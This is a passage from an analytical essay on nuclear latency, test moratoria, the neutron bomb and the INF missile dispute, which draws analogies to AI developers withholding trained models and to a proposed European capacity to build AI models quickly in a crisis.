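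Fuhrmann and Tkach then tested whether latency deters. For pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they estimated how likely one was to start a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) with the other. They controlled for other influences used in earlier research on nuclear weapons and conflict. A dispute was nearly 40 percent less likely if the potential target was latent. Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for active weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach called the findings preliminary and said that they had shown a correlation, which need not be causal.

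Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes to test whether it works as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip or brings sanctions and preventive strikes. They also predicted that after the 2015 agreement Iran's latency was more likely to harm its economy and security than to help them. Sanctions and two wars have since borne out this prediction, although the agreement had collapsed by then.

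The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because latency might reduce ordinary border incidents but bring more sanctions, and a count of disputes would show only the first effect. Both studies also compare countries that chose to build these plants with countries that didn't, and the two groups differ in wealth, alliances and enemies in ways that are hard to control for. The 2015 test counted a country as latent if it had one operating plant of any size, so Yugoslavia's laboratory scored the same as Japan's industry, and we can learn little from the average about how much latency is useful.

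Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) argues that a country seeking concessions from Washington has a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. His 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, develops the argument through case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. A country that can't yet make bomb material has little to threaten with, while one with a large stock finds it hard to convince anyone that it will stop. Its bargaining position is best around the time it is becoming able to produce the material. Iran's history fits this well. It won a favourable agreement in 2015, when its breakout time was two or three months, and got nothing comparable later, when breakout took a week or two. However, American politics had also changed by then, and four cases can't prove the rule.

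Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, uses new statistics and cases and reaches a conclusion between the earlier ones. It finds that latency can deter and bring influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways latency might deter. A potential attacker might fear that an attack would drive the victim to build a bomb, fear that the victim would finish one during a long war and use it, or be unsure whether the victim already had one. None of these stopped the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, even though by the second war nobody outside the country could account for its uranium.

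Rivals sometimes respond to latency with programmes of their own. Argentina and Brazil both built secret enrichment plants during the Cold War, each partly out of concern about the other. They ended the competition by opening their plants to each other and in 1991 founded a joint inspection agency, which still operates. In 2018 Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Because the pledge depends on Iran developing a bomb, it in principle gives Iran a reason to stop short of building one. But it also gives Saudi Arabia a reason to acquire the plants that would make the pledge believable.

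### Could latency replace the weapons?

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed latency for every nuclear power at once. He observed that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and wanted to use that knowledge as a deterrent. The powers would destroy their arsenals but keep the ability to rebuild them within a short, agreed time. A government that thought about cheating would know that its victims could rearm too, so factories and blueprints would deter governments as missiles do now. Schell would also have allowed defences strong enough to blunt an attack by a cheater with a few hidden bombs.

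Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, made a more cautious proposal in the 1990s. Under a system of "virtual nuclear arsenals", states would keep the parts of their weapons but store them separately under monitoring, so that no weapon would remain assembled. Reassembly would take days or weeks, which would prevent accidental and hasty launches while leaving each state more able to respond than under Schell's proposal.

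The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped found deterrence theory, replied to such ideas in a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* He expected countries in a disarmed world to make secret plans to rearm first. A dozen or so would have teams ready to rebuild weapons at short notice and lists of their rivals' nuclear plants to strike before those rivals could do the same. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, because whoever got the first few weapons could use them to coerce or disarm everyone else.

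The main question is how much a state would gain by rearming first. Today the largest powers would gain very little from a head start, because missiles their rivals have hidden in submarines would survive a surprise attack. Centrifuge plants and warhead factories are in known places, and a state that relied on them instead might be unable to respond if it lost them. Schell would spread out and protect the means of rearmament so that no first strike could destroy them all. That would help, but inspectors would find it harder to check that no state had started rearming early.

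The war of June 2025 supports Schelling on one point, since two governments bombed a rival's plants to stop it from arming. It was not a fair test of Schell's scheme, however, because the United States has nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly does, and Iran could not threaten to rebuild faster than they could. Argentina and Brazil come closer to mutual latency and have stayed at peace, but they had no serious quarrel by the time they opened their plants. Schelling's objection is strongest for hostile states of similar strength, and no such pair has yet relied on latency alone.

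### "AI latency" for Europe

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that European countries should do with AI what Japan has done with nuclear technology. They say Europe can't afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, and cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade. But European governments and companies that only buy foreign AI will have nothing to fall back on if a supplier cuts them off. Ward-Jackson and McBride therefore want Europe to maintain the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis.

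Each country in a coalition of the willing would start from a national laboratory or company, such as Mistral in France. The countries would practise distilling and adapting open-weight models, as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme has done with the American Llama and Chinese Qwen models. They would also share data and computing power, train specialists, and get government departments used to switching between suppliers. They would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access to models in critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an AI equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the clause that treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all.

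This makes sense as insurance. It could also deter modestly, because a supplier gains less by threatening to cut off a customer who can replace it. Fuhrmann would class this as deterrence by denial, in which the threatened party makes a hostile act less rewarding, whereas Kukoč's threat worked by punishment. European latency would therefore alarm other countries much less than Iran's did and give them little reason to race.

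The proposal does not say how long the breakout would take, and for AI that is hard to calculate. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 will be as useful in a bomb in ten years as it is today, but a model that is good enough in 2026 may be of little use by 2028. Europe would have to keep improving its latent capability just to keep its breakout time the same. Europe also depends heavily on chips designed in the United States. Export restrictions, one of the proposed triggers, could stop new chips from arriving just when Europe needed them. Chips already installed would keep working, so Europe's ability to break out would depend largely on how many it had.

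The comparison with nuclear latency fails for a developer that has already trained a model and is withholding it. Because the model already exists, while a latent state has yet to build a weapon, the developer resembles Britain with its gas bombs in 1942 more than it resembles Japan. Inspectors watching a centrifuge plant may detect a breakout while there is still time to respond, but a company's competitors might learn of a deployment only afterwards. Bombing a data centre would not reliably remove the capability, because copies of the weights may be stored elsewhere. Stolen weights also give the thief a finished model, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge design must still build the plant and enrich the uranium.

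A closer counterpart to Japan would be a developer that has the chips, data and staff to train a dangerous model but has chosen not to start, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. Outsiders could estimate that developer's breakout time from its number of chips and the computation training needs, much as they estimate a country's from its centrifuges and uranium. Their estimate would go out of date whenever the developer found a more efficient way to train, and outsiders might not hear about it.

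## Nuclear test moratoria since 1958

Countries with nuclear weapons can choose not to test them. Designers find it hard to trust a new warhead until they have exploded one, so a government that stops testing keeps its weapons but gives up much of its ability to improve its arsenal. Governments usually stop by declaring a moratorium, which they can end just as easily. They have declared moratoria repeatedly since 1958, usually after considering what their rivals would do.

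### The pause of 1958 to 1961

From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

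All three powers hurried through more tests in the final weeks and then stopped, though the Soviet Union went on until 3 November. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first.

Premier Nikita Khrushchev repeated the promise at a Moscow rally on 21 June 1961. Nineteen days later, he summoned his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would restart in the autumn (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading designers, was the only person there to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to politicians.

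Neither the United States nor Britain had tested. France had exploded four bombs in the Sahara since February 1960, and Soviet negotiators had warned that French tests might compel them to resume. The Soviet promise depended on what "the Western powers" did, which left room for that argument, but Moscow had tolerated French tests for more than a year. Wellerstein gives more weight to the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev's wish to look tough to the new president, John F. Kennedy, and the small number of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States.

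The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. It set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The largest, at about 50 megatons, was more than 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A later list at Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 59 Soviet tests for 1961 and 79 for 1962. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April. It carried out 96 tests in 1962, its most in any year. Britain joined in with "great reluctance", according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*.

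The pause seems to have delayed tests more than it prevented them. The two superpowers averaged about 61 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with 48 in 1957. The pause slowed the design of new warheads, but both sides kept building warheads of existing designs, and the American stockpile roughly tripled to more than 22,000 weapons.

### Readiness as a source of distrust

The evidence that the Soviet Union negotiated in bad faith during the moratorium is mixed. In a March 1962 speech, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy told Americans that Soviet preparations had been "secretly underway for many months" before the tests, and he treated this as proof of bad faith. Soviet scientists could work quickly, however. Khrushchev gave them 53 days' notice, and they designed and built the 50-megaton bomb in under four months. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative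 dates the first test tunnels at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, to 1960, although the Soviet Union did not test underground there until 1964. The tunnels might have been part of a plan to break the moratorium or a precaution in case the Americans did.

The Americans were also taking precautions. William Ogle, a physicist who helped run the American tests, records that by 1961 Nevada had eight or ten underground sites able to take a full-scale nuclear explosion. Officials had justified them as readiness work, earthquake-detection research or studies of weapons effects. In July, newspapers described two of the tunnel complexes. When a laboratory director then asked for more construction, the general responsible refused because his instructions were to do nothing that the press might notice. Norman Ramsey, a physicist advising the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the test programme,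 thought instead that if the world found out, the preparations would show that the United States was serious and would not harm the talks.

The US government mostly stayed discreet and had also let its Pacific test organisation dissolve. It could therefore respond to the Soviet tests with a small underground explosion within two weeks, but needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric testing.

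Kennedy concluded that the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium", and that it could not simply stay ready to test during one, because good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen. He also wanted inspectors to look for test preparations as well as tests, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. Less than a year later, he postponed tests in Nevada to help negotiations, but said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that the country remained ready to resume "at any time". This was easier to promise because the test programme had just been running at full speed, rather than sitting idle for three years.

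The negotiations led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Washington had first asked for 20 inspections a year and was later considering five or six, while Moscow would accept two or three at most. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". After the treaty, underground testing became routine.

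### Gorbachev's pause, 1985 to 1987

A few months after suspending missile deployments in Europe, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He offered to extend the moratorium past the end of the year if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of its own.

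The events of 1961 still influenced American thinking in 1985. That September, in the foreword to Ogle's book, John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, warned that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret, while the United States could not. He quoted Kennedy's remark that being fooled a second time would be America's own fault.

Gorbachev extended the pause repeatedly and made it easier to check. In the summer of 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That December his government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February, quickly enough to show that it had kept its test site ready. The United States had tested about two dozen times during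 the Soviet pause.

Both sides could observe this trigger, and Moscow acted on it exactly as it had said it would. But it failed to restrain Washington, which could keep testing without penalty as long as the Soviet Union waited. No burst of tests like that of 1961 followed. The Soviet Union held 23 tests in 1987, fewer than in 1984, and its newspapers began to report them the next day (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*). In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's sites. Gorbachev's pause may have helped make that possible, but relations were improving for many other reasons too.

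### The American law of 1992

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared another pause a year later. France suspended its tests in April 1992. Congress then passed a law, which President George H. W. Bush opposed, stopping American tests for nine months and then allowing at most 15, mainly to improve safety. The law banned all American tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush signed it on 2 October 1992, nine days after the most recent American nuclear test.

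The American pause of 1992 resembles a reserve pledge more than the others do. The United States kept a capability that everyone knew it had, promised not to use it, and wrote the condition for ending the pause into law. Because a president could not end the pause alone, the promise was more believable than Eisenhower's.

President Clinton never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 he said that if another country tested, he would order preparations for an American test. China tested that October and Clinton gave the order, but no American test followed. In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested, which met the condition in the law and lifted its prohibition. The United States still did not test, because an American test would not have solved any problem that the Indian and Pakistani tests created.

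Nuclear testing fell sharply after 1992. The United States tested about 15 times a year in the 1980s and six times in 1992, and has not tested since. Worldwide, governments held about 42 tests a year between 1945 and 1992, but only 23 in total in the 34 years since. France and China conducted 13 of those, all before the end of July 1996, India and Pakistan conducted four, and North Korea conducted six.

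### Keeping weapons without testing them

The American weapons laboratories accepted the end of testing partly because the government paid for a replacement, stockpile stewardship. A warhead contains a hollow shell of plutonium, which conventional explosives crush until a chain reaction starts. Over the decades the explosives can crack, the plutonium changes as it decays, and other parts corrode. Before 1992 designers could check an ageing weapon by exploding one. Now technicians take apart a sample of each type every year and replace worn parts with close copies.

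Scientists also study the physics of the explosion in pieces. In subcritical experiments, carried out in tunnels in Nevada, they use explosives to compress plutonium in amounts or shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. X-ray machines photograph mock warheads as they implode, and giant lasers briefly produce the temperatures and pressures found inside a thermonuclear weapon. The results go into computer simulations, which designers check against data from more than 1,000 past American tests. Each year the laboratory directors tell the president whether they need a nuclear test to be confident in the stockpile. They had not asked for one by the time President Trump called for tests in 2025.

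The stewardship programme cost about $4.5 billion a year in its early days, but the United States gave up very little that it needed militarily by not testing. It had already tested the designs in its stockpile and no longer had a Soviet programme to stay ahead of. It also had far more test data than any other country, including China, which had held only 45 tests. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. Stewardship is less useful to a country that wants an entirely new kind of warhead or has little past data to check its simulations against.

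### The treaty and its monitoring network

Negotiators in Geneva worked on a complete test ban from January 1994. China and France said they needed some final tests first, and held them. The talks ended in August 1996 without the unanimity the rules required (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*), so supporters took the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Two weeks later, Clinton signed the treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small.

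The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified the treaty but later withdrew its ratification. Still, the treaty had 188 signatories by October 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and no state was openly violating it.

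About nine-tenths of the treaty's planned monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories is already in operation. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, the same as the number of control posts proposed in 1958. Others detect sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere. In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, put the actual threshold at about half a kiloton, a tenth of the 1958 figure for underground tests. Seismometers detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton, in 2006, when the network was only partly built.

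The main weakness is below that threshold, where the network may miss a very small nuclear explosion or be unable to tell it from a chemical blast or an earthquake, according to the Arms Control Association. A tester can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method that American critics of the first moratorium were already discussing in 1959. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force, so the countries that refuse to ratify it are also blocking the best way to resolve suspicions about each other. Money is also short, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

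### From Russia's withdrawal to December 2026

President Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia's ratification in November 2023. He said this merely matched the American position, and that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. Russia remained a signatory, and its monitoring stations kept sending data.

Meanwhile, satellite photographs showed new tunnels and buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites. Some of this work had an innocent explanation. The United States conducts its subcritical experiments underground in Nevada, and Khalturin and colleagues noted in 2005 that Russia was still conducting nuclear experiments at Novaya Zemlya. But from above, a tunnel for a permitted experiment looks much like one for a forbidden test.

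On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the military, tests warheads, so some listeners thought he meant missiles. The energy secretary soon said the planned tests did not involve nuclear explosions. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied. Within a week of the announcement, Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible preparations to test.

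The accusation became more specific in February 2026, when American officials said that China had conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data as inconclusive. China may have broken its promise in a way that the network could not prove, but if the officials are wrong, the United States might end its own pause in response to an earthquake. The trigger "on an equal basis" depends on what rivals do, but in this case the rivals deny testing and no neutral party can settle the question.

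So far the governments have responded with talks and measurements. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Washington and Beijing had been quietly discussing the matter. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the blast imitated the muffled kind of test that American officials suspect China of conducting.

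In October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a source who said that China had raised the idea first and that the sites under discussion included American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Laboratory visits would build some trust, but only instruments or observers at the test sites could address the suspicion about Lop Nur.

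No government had openly resumed nuclear explosions by early December 2026, but some Americans want the United States to do so. Bolt (2026) reports in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* that Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, wants tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack. Kennedy gave a similar reason for testing in 1962, when he worried that a nuclear explosion might black out American radar and communications.

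### Why some pauses lasted

Better detection cannot by itself explain why the later pauses held. Khrushchev ended the first pause with easily detected atmospheric explosions, two days after announcing that he would resume testing, and the United States tested openly throughout Gorbachev's pause. Better detection has done more to reduce suspicion. In 1961 the physicist Edward Teller could claim that the Soviet Union had been testing underground all along, and nobody could prove him wrong. Since 1996 governments have not had to worry that a rival was secretly testing large weapons, and the remaining accusations concern explosions near or below the monitoring network's detection threshold.

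Staying ready to test is a harder problem. A government that lets its test site decay may need months to respond to a rival's test, as the United States did in 1961, but if it keeps preparing the site, it looks as though it is about to cheat. In recent decades, American officials have planned on two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented test. They could accept that delay because a rival's test would not have made existing American warheads less effective. In 1961, by contrast, both superpowers were still designing their first generation of long-range missile warheads, and a few months of tests seemed to matter a great deal.

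The most convincing explanation is that states stop testing when they have little to lose by waiting. France and China stopped once they had finished their final series, and the United States stopped when it had a mature stockpile and a substitute for testing, known as stockpile stewardship. The end of the Cold War left states with less to lose by waiting at the same time, so it is hard to say how much stewardship contributed. India is a partial exception. Some Indian scientists doubt that the country's thermonuclear device worked properly in 1998, yet India has not tested again, probably because a test would endanger the civilian nuclear trade it has since gained.

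A withheld AI model has more in common with the warheads of 1961 than with those of 1992. Its owner is still in a fast-moving competition and could lose a great deal by waiting. The model can also be ready to deploy within hours, with no need for a tunnel that a satellite might photograph. Using it internally would reduce the disadvantage of withholding it from customers, much as stewardship reduced the disadvantage of not testing. But subcritical experiments mostly keep old weapons working, whereas AI research with a withheld model would add to its owner's lead.

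## The neutron bomb and intermediate-range missiles: deployment made conditional on the other side

Between 1978 and 2025, American, NATO and Russian leaders said they would decide whether to field particular weapons based on what the other side did. Apart from the gas pledges of the Second World War, these statements are the closest precedents for building a capability and holding it in reserve. Test moratoriums are less similar because they do not keep a finished weapon out of service.

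### Carter defers the neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead that released more of its energy as radiation, and less as blast and heat, than older designs. Its neutrons could kill tank crews through their armour. The US Army wanted it for short-range Lance missiles and eight-inch artillery shells in Europe, where the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had 19,500 tanks facing NATO's 7,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Neutron bomb*. NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons against a tank attack if necessary, but the older warheads would have devastated the country it was defending, so Moscow had reason to doubt the threat. Critics argued that a bomb NATO was more willing to use would make nuclear war more likely.

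The Washington Post drew attention to the programme in June 1977, less than five months after Jimmy Carter became president. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), Carter wanted the European allies to commit to deployment before he committed to production, and they wanted him to go first. His advisers also hoped to trade the bomb for limits on the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviet news agency TASS answered that the two weapons had "no relation".

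In a January 1978 letter, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed a different bargain, a mutual ban on producing neutron weapons. If the United States went ahead, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to "meet the challenge", as it had when atomic weapons first appeared. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1978) reproduces the letter.

In March NATO negotiators reached a compromise on production and deployment, but Carter thought the allies' assurances were too vague and cancelled the meeting that would have announced it. He first decided not to build the bomb at all, but his shocked advisers persuaded him to call the decision a deferral. On 7 April, in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) said his later decision would "be influenced by the degree to which the Soviet Union shows restraint" in its arms programmes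 and force deployments. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had suggested this link only four days earlier, according to Viola (2015) in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, a dissertation based on declassified files.

This condition covered almost everything the Soviet armed forces did, and Carter set no threshold or deadline. A month later, the Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) criticized the decision for depending on "some unspecified reciprocal restraint". By then, as Papers Past's *Brezhnev calls for cuts, but Bonn firm on N-bomb* shows, newspapers were describing the condition as a reduction of Warsaw Pact forces in Central Europe, although Carter's statement had not mentioned one.

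It is also doubtful that Soviet restraint would have decided the matter. Viola argues that Carter deferred the bomb because he feared its use would lead to all-out nuclear war, which made it useless on the battlefield. But Viola also quotes an August 1978 message in which Carter said he would produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them". Moscow could not have met that condition, because it depended on the allies.

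### What Moscow did, and what Washington went on building

TASS dismissed the deferral as a tactic, but before the end of April Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would not start producing neutron weapons unless the United States did. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978* (1978) records that Soviet leaders had wanted Washington to hear of their response in advance, so they evidently meant it as a reply. Carter said the pledge had "no significance", because nobody was threatening the Soviet Union with huge tank armies. Brezhnev had promised to forgo a weapon he hardly needed while he kept deploying the SS-20, which he wanted.

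In October 1978 the Carter administration announced that it would begin making components for neutron warheads. The Soviet newspaper Izvestia accused Carter of introducing the weapon piecemeal, according to The Press' *Crucial time for S.A.L.T. in Moscow* (1978). The accusation had some merit. Viola found that the United States made the essential components between 1978 and 1980 but did not assemble them, and in March 1980 Carter told a visiting German politician, "we are still building the neutron bomb". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's more restrained account, the new warheads could accept a "special component" that nobody would build without a separate decision. On either account, Carter had greatly shortened the breakout time while production was officially deferred.

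### Reagan builds the bomb and keeps it at home

President Ronald Reagan ended the deferral in August 1981 without asking the allies to commit to anything. *National Security Decision Directive Number 7* (1981) authorised production but required the weapons to be stored in the United States, barred the armed forces from issuing them to combat units, and required a presidential memorandum for any later deployment. Reagan announced the decision within days of signing the directive, but the government still redacted the weapon's name when it released the document in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the missing words were almost certainly "enhanced radiation" (FAS (2012)).

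The Christian Science Monitor reported that aircraft could bring the warheads to Europe in eight hours, and that they would stay in America until NATO countries asked for them or agreed to take them. This arrangement resembled a reserve in most respects, because the United States had built the weapon, disclosed it and withheld it. But their release depended on allied consent, probably in a crisis, and the Soviet Union could not prevent that release by holding back a weapon of its own.

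Reagan's order met the condition in Brezhnev's 1978 promise, but the Soviet Union apparently did not start production in response. *China and the Neutron Bomb*, a paper published by Stanford University, reports the Soviet claim to have tested a neutron bomb but never produced one. That claim is in some doubt, because a CIA report from 2000 described a very small Russian warhead with tailored radiation, developed from Soviet tests in the early 1980s that simulated the American bomb. By then Russia had lost its advantage in conventional forces and had more use for such a weapon.

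The controversy also interested France and China, which had not been party to it. France started producing a neutron weapon in 1982 and cancelled it four years later. According to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), China began research after its press followed the American debate in 1977. Some Chinese weapons scientists thought the project unnecessary, but the Soviet Union's alarm had made the bomb more attractive to Chinese leaders. China tested a design in September 1988 and put it in what one scientist called a "technology reserve". There is no evidence that China ever deployed it. A US congressional report later accused China of stealing the design of the Lance warhead, and China replied that it had mastered the technology itself.

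The United States never sent its neutron bombs to Europe. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons eliminated, because a surprise Soviet invasion was no longer a realistic threat. The United States dismantled its last neutron artillery shell in 2003.

### NATO commits to deploying first

Carter's reversal in 1978 angered the allies, especially the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had taken political risks to support the bomb. They handled their answer to the SS-20 differently. On 12 December 1979 NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. At the same time, the United States would offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The ministers argued that they needed "a commitment to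 deployments" as a basis for serious negotiations.

This became known as the dual-track decision. German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979) summarises it as a plan to deploy from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then. In the communiqué itself, NATO was less exact, promising only to examine its needs "in the light of concrete results". Unlike the holder of a reserve, NATO faced a rival that had already deployed, and NATO would deploy its own missiles on a known date unless the talks succeeded.

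Brezhnev offered to stop deploying SS-20s if NATO dropped its deployment plans. NATO had no land-based missiles of this range in Europe, so a freeze would have preserved the Soviet lead. Talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981, shortly after Reagan had proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. One obstacle was a Soviet demand to count British and French nuclear weapons. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans were marching against the American missiles, and Soviet leaders could still hope that the protests would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions.

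The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the first Pershing IIs began to arrive. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow then ended the freeze Brezhnev had declared in 1982 on new SS-20s in the European part of the Soviet Union, and announced that it would move shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Carrying out the threat therefore led at first to more missiles on both sides.

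Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, including every SS-20. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other.

The 1979 threat to deploy did not restrain the Soviet Union, which kept adding SS-20s for the next four years. It agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles on both sides only after the American ones had arrived. Deployment gave Moscow a reason to bargain that the plan had not, because a Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes and removing it was worth concessions. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and was willing to admit inspectors, whereas his predecessors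 had faced the same missiles and walked out of the talks. Deployment was probably necessary for the treaty but not sufficient.

NATO could risk this approach because it could later withdraw the missiles. An AI developer that deployed a model to gain a bargaining advantage could switch it off, but by then competitors might have copied the model's abilities through distillation.

### The treaty collapses over one missile

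From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, just under the limit, and complained that the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. American officials also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 with NATO's support. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same type of launcher as those in Romania, which gave the Russian complaint some support.

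President Vladimir Putin responded with a promise close to a reserve pledge. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* quotes him as promising not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in "any given region" until American ones "are deployed there". Russia asked NATO to make the same promise.

NATO refused because it believed Russia had already fielded several battalions of the 9M729. If so, the offer would have left NATO with no such missiles while Russia kept the ones it had, much as Brezhnev's freeze would have done. Russia saw the offer as equal because it denied that the 9M729 was a banned missile.

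In October 2020 Putin tried to meet the objection by offering to keep the 9M729 out of Russia's European territory if NATO kept similar missiles out of Europe. He also proposed mutual inspections. Russian inspectors would visit the American missile-defence sites in Europe, and NATO's would visit bases in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that the 9M729 was not there. NATO again found the offer unconvincing. Finding no 9M729 in Kaliningrad would not have shown how far the missile could fly or where else Russia kept it. Russia had displayed a launcher and a missile container in Moscow in January 2019, but most NATO countries stayed away because a parked launcher could not show the missile's range either.

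The two sides came closer in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2021 Russia proposed that neither country place such missiles where they could strike the other's territory. The United States replied in January that it was willing to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawk cruise missiles at the sites in Romania and Poland, if Russia opened two of its own missile bases to similar checks.

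### Moscow declares the condition met

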